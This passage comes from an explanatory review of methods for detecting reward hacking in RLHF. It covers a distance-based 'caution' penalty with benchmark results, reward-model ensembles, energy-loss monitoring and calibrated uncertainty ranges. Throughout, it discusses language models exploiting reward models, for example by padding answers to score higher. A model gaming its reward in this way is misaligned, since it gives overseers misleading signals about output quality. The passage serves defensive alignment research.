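r(x) − λ · ‖g(x) − h(x)‖²

where λ now sets the strength of the penalty. The error should be larger for responses unlike those in the small network's training data. Yu and colleagues used this method, called caution, for best-of-N sampling with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained the small network only on responses to school mathematics problems from GSM8K, then tested it on three benchmarks with checkable answers:

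| Method of choosing a response | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone, at the best N | 79.3% | 11.5% | 17.3% |
| Reward alone, N = 512 | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Caution alone, N = 512 | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |
| Reward and caution, N = 512 | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |

Caution prevented most of the loss on GSM8K, where combining it with the reward worked slightly better than caution alone. On the other two benchmarks, adding the reward made the choice worse. On GSM8K at N = 512, features from the reward model's hidden state gave a best result of 81.0%, compared with 74.9% for features from a random network. Small networks that reproduced the hidden state more accurately usually worked slightly worse, probably because they could also reproduce the features of unusual responses.

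This casts doubt on the idea that a warning needs a compressed representation, although it isn't a test of InfoRM, since the detector and the task are different. Yu and colleagues also criticise methods that keep the whole distribution of chosen responses close to the original, because these can exclude unusual responses that are better. Caution has a milder form of the same problem. It works best when the model's typical answers are right, and it favours the expected answer format. In one example, it moved a wrong, badly formatted answer from 1st to 996th out of 1,000.

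### Other measures of reward uncertainty

Ensembles estimate uncertainty from disagreement instead of distance. A developer trains several reward models and uses, for example, the lowest of their rewards. If three models give a response 5, 4 and −1, the average is 2.7 but the lowest reward is −1. In a comparison of Llama 2 models on Anthropic's helpful prompts, GPT-4 preferred the responses of the model trained using InfoRM with the distance penalty 45.5% of the time, and those of the model trained using an ensemble of this kind 16.7% of the time. The reward models in an ensemble can also share a mistake. If they all learned from the same comparisons that longer answers are better, none will penalize padding.

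*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) lists dropout as another option. Dropout randomly switches off units, and Feinman and colleagues used it on images. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* monitors the language model instead of the reward model. It measures energy loss, which is how much the sum of the absolute values in a representation falls across the last layer, and found that an excessive rise in this loss often accompanied exploitation. But the paper partly relied on InfoRM's outliers to check its results, so it doesn't provide independent support for those outliers.

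*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) trains a reward model to predict a range of rewards for each response. It adjusts the ranges on held-out data so that they contain the right value at the intended rate, and treats a wide range as a warning. Guarantees of this kind usually hold only when new responses resemble the held-out ones, and reinforcement learning can produce responses that don't.

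*RewardUQ* (2026) compares uncertainty-aware reward models in a common framework, on both their accuracy and the quality of their uncertainty estimates. It leaves out reinforcement learning to avoid confusing the quality of an estimate with the effects of training. We therefore can't tell from its rankings which estimates remain reliable once a language model is optimising against them.
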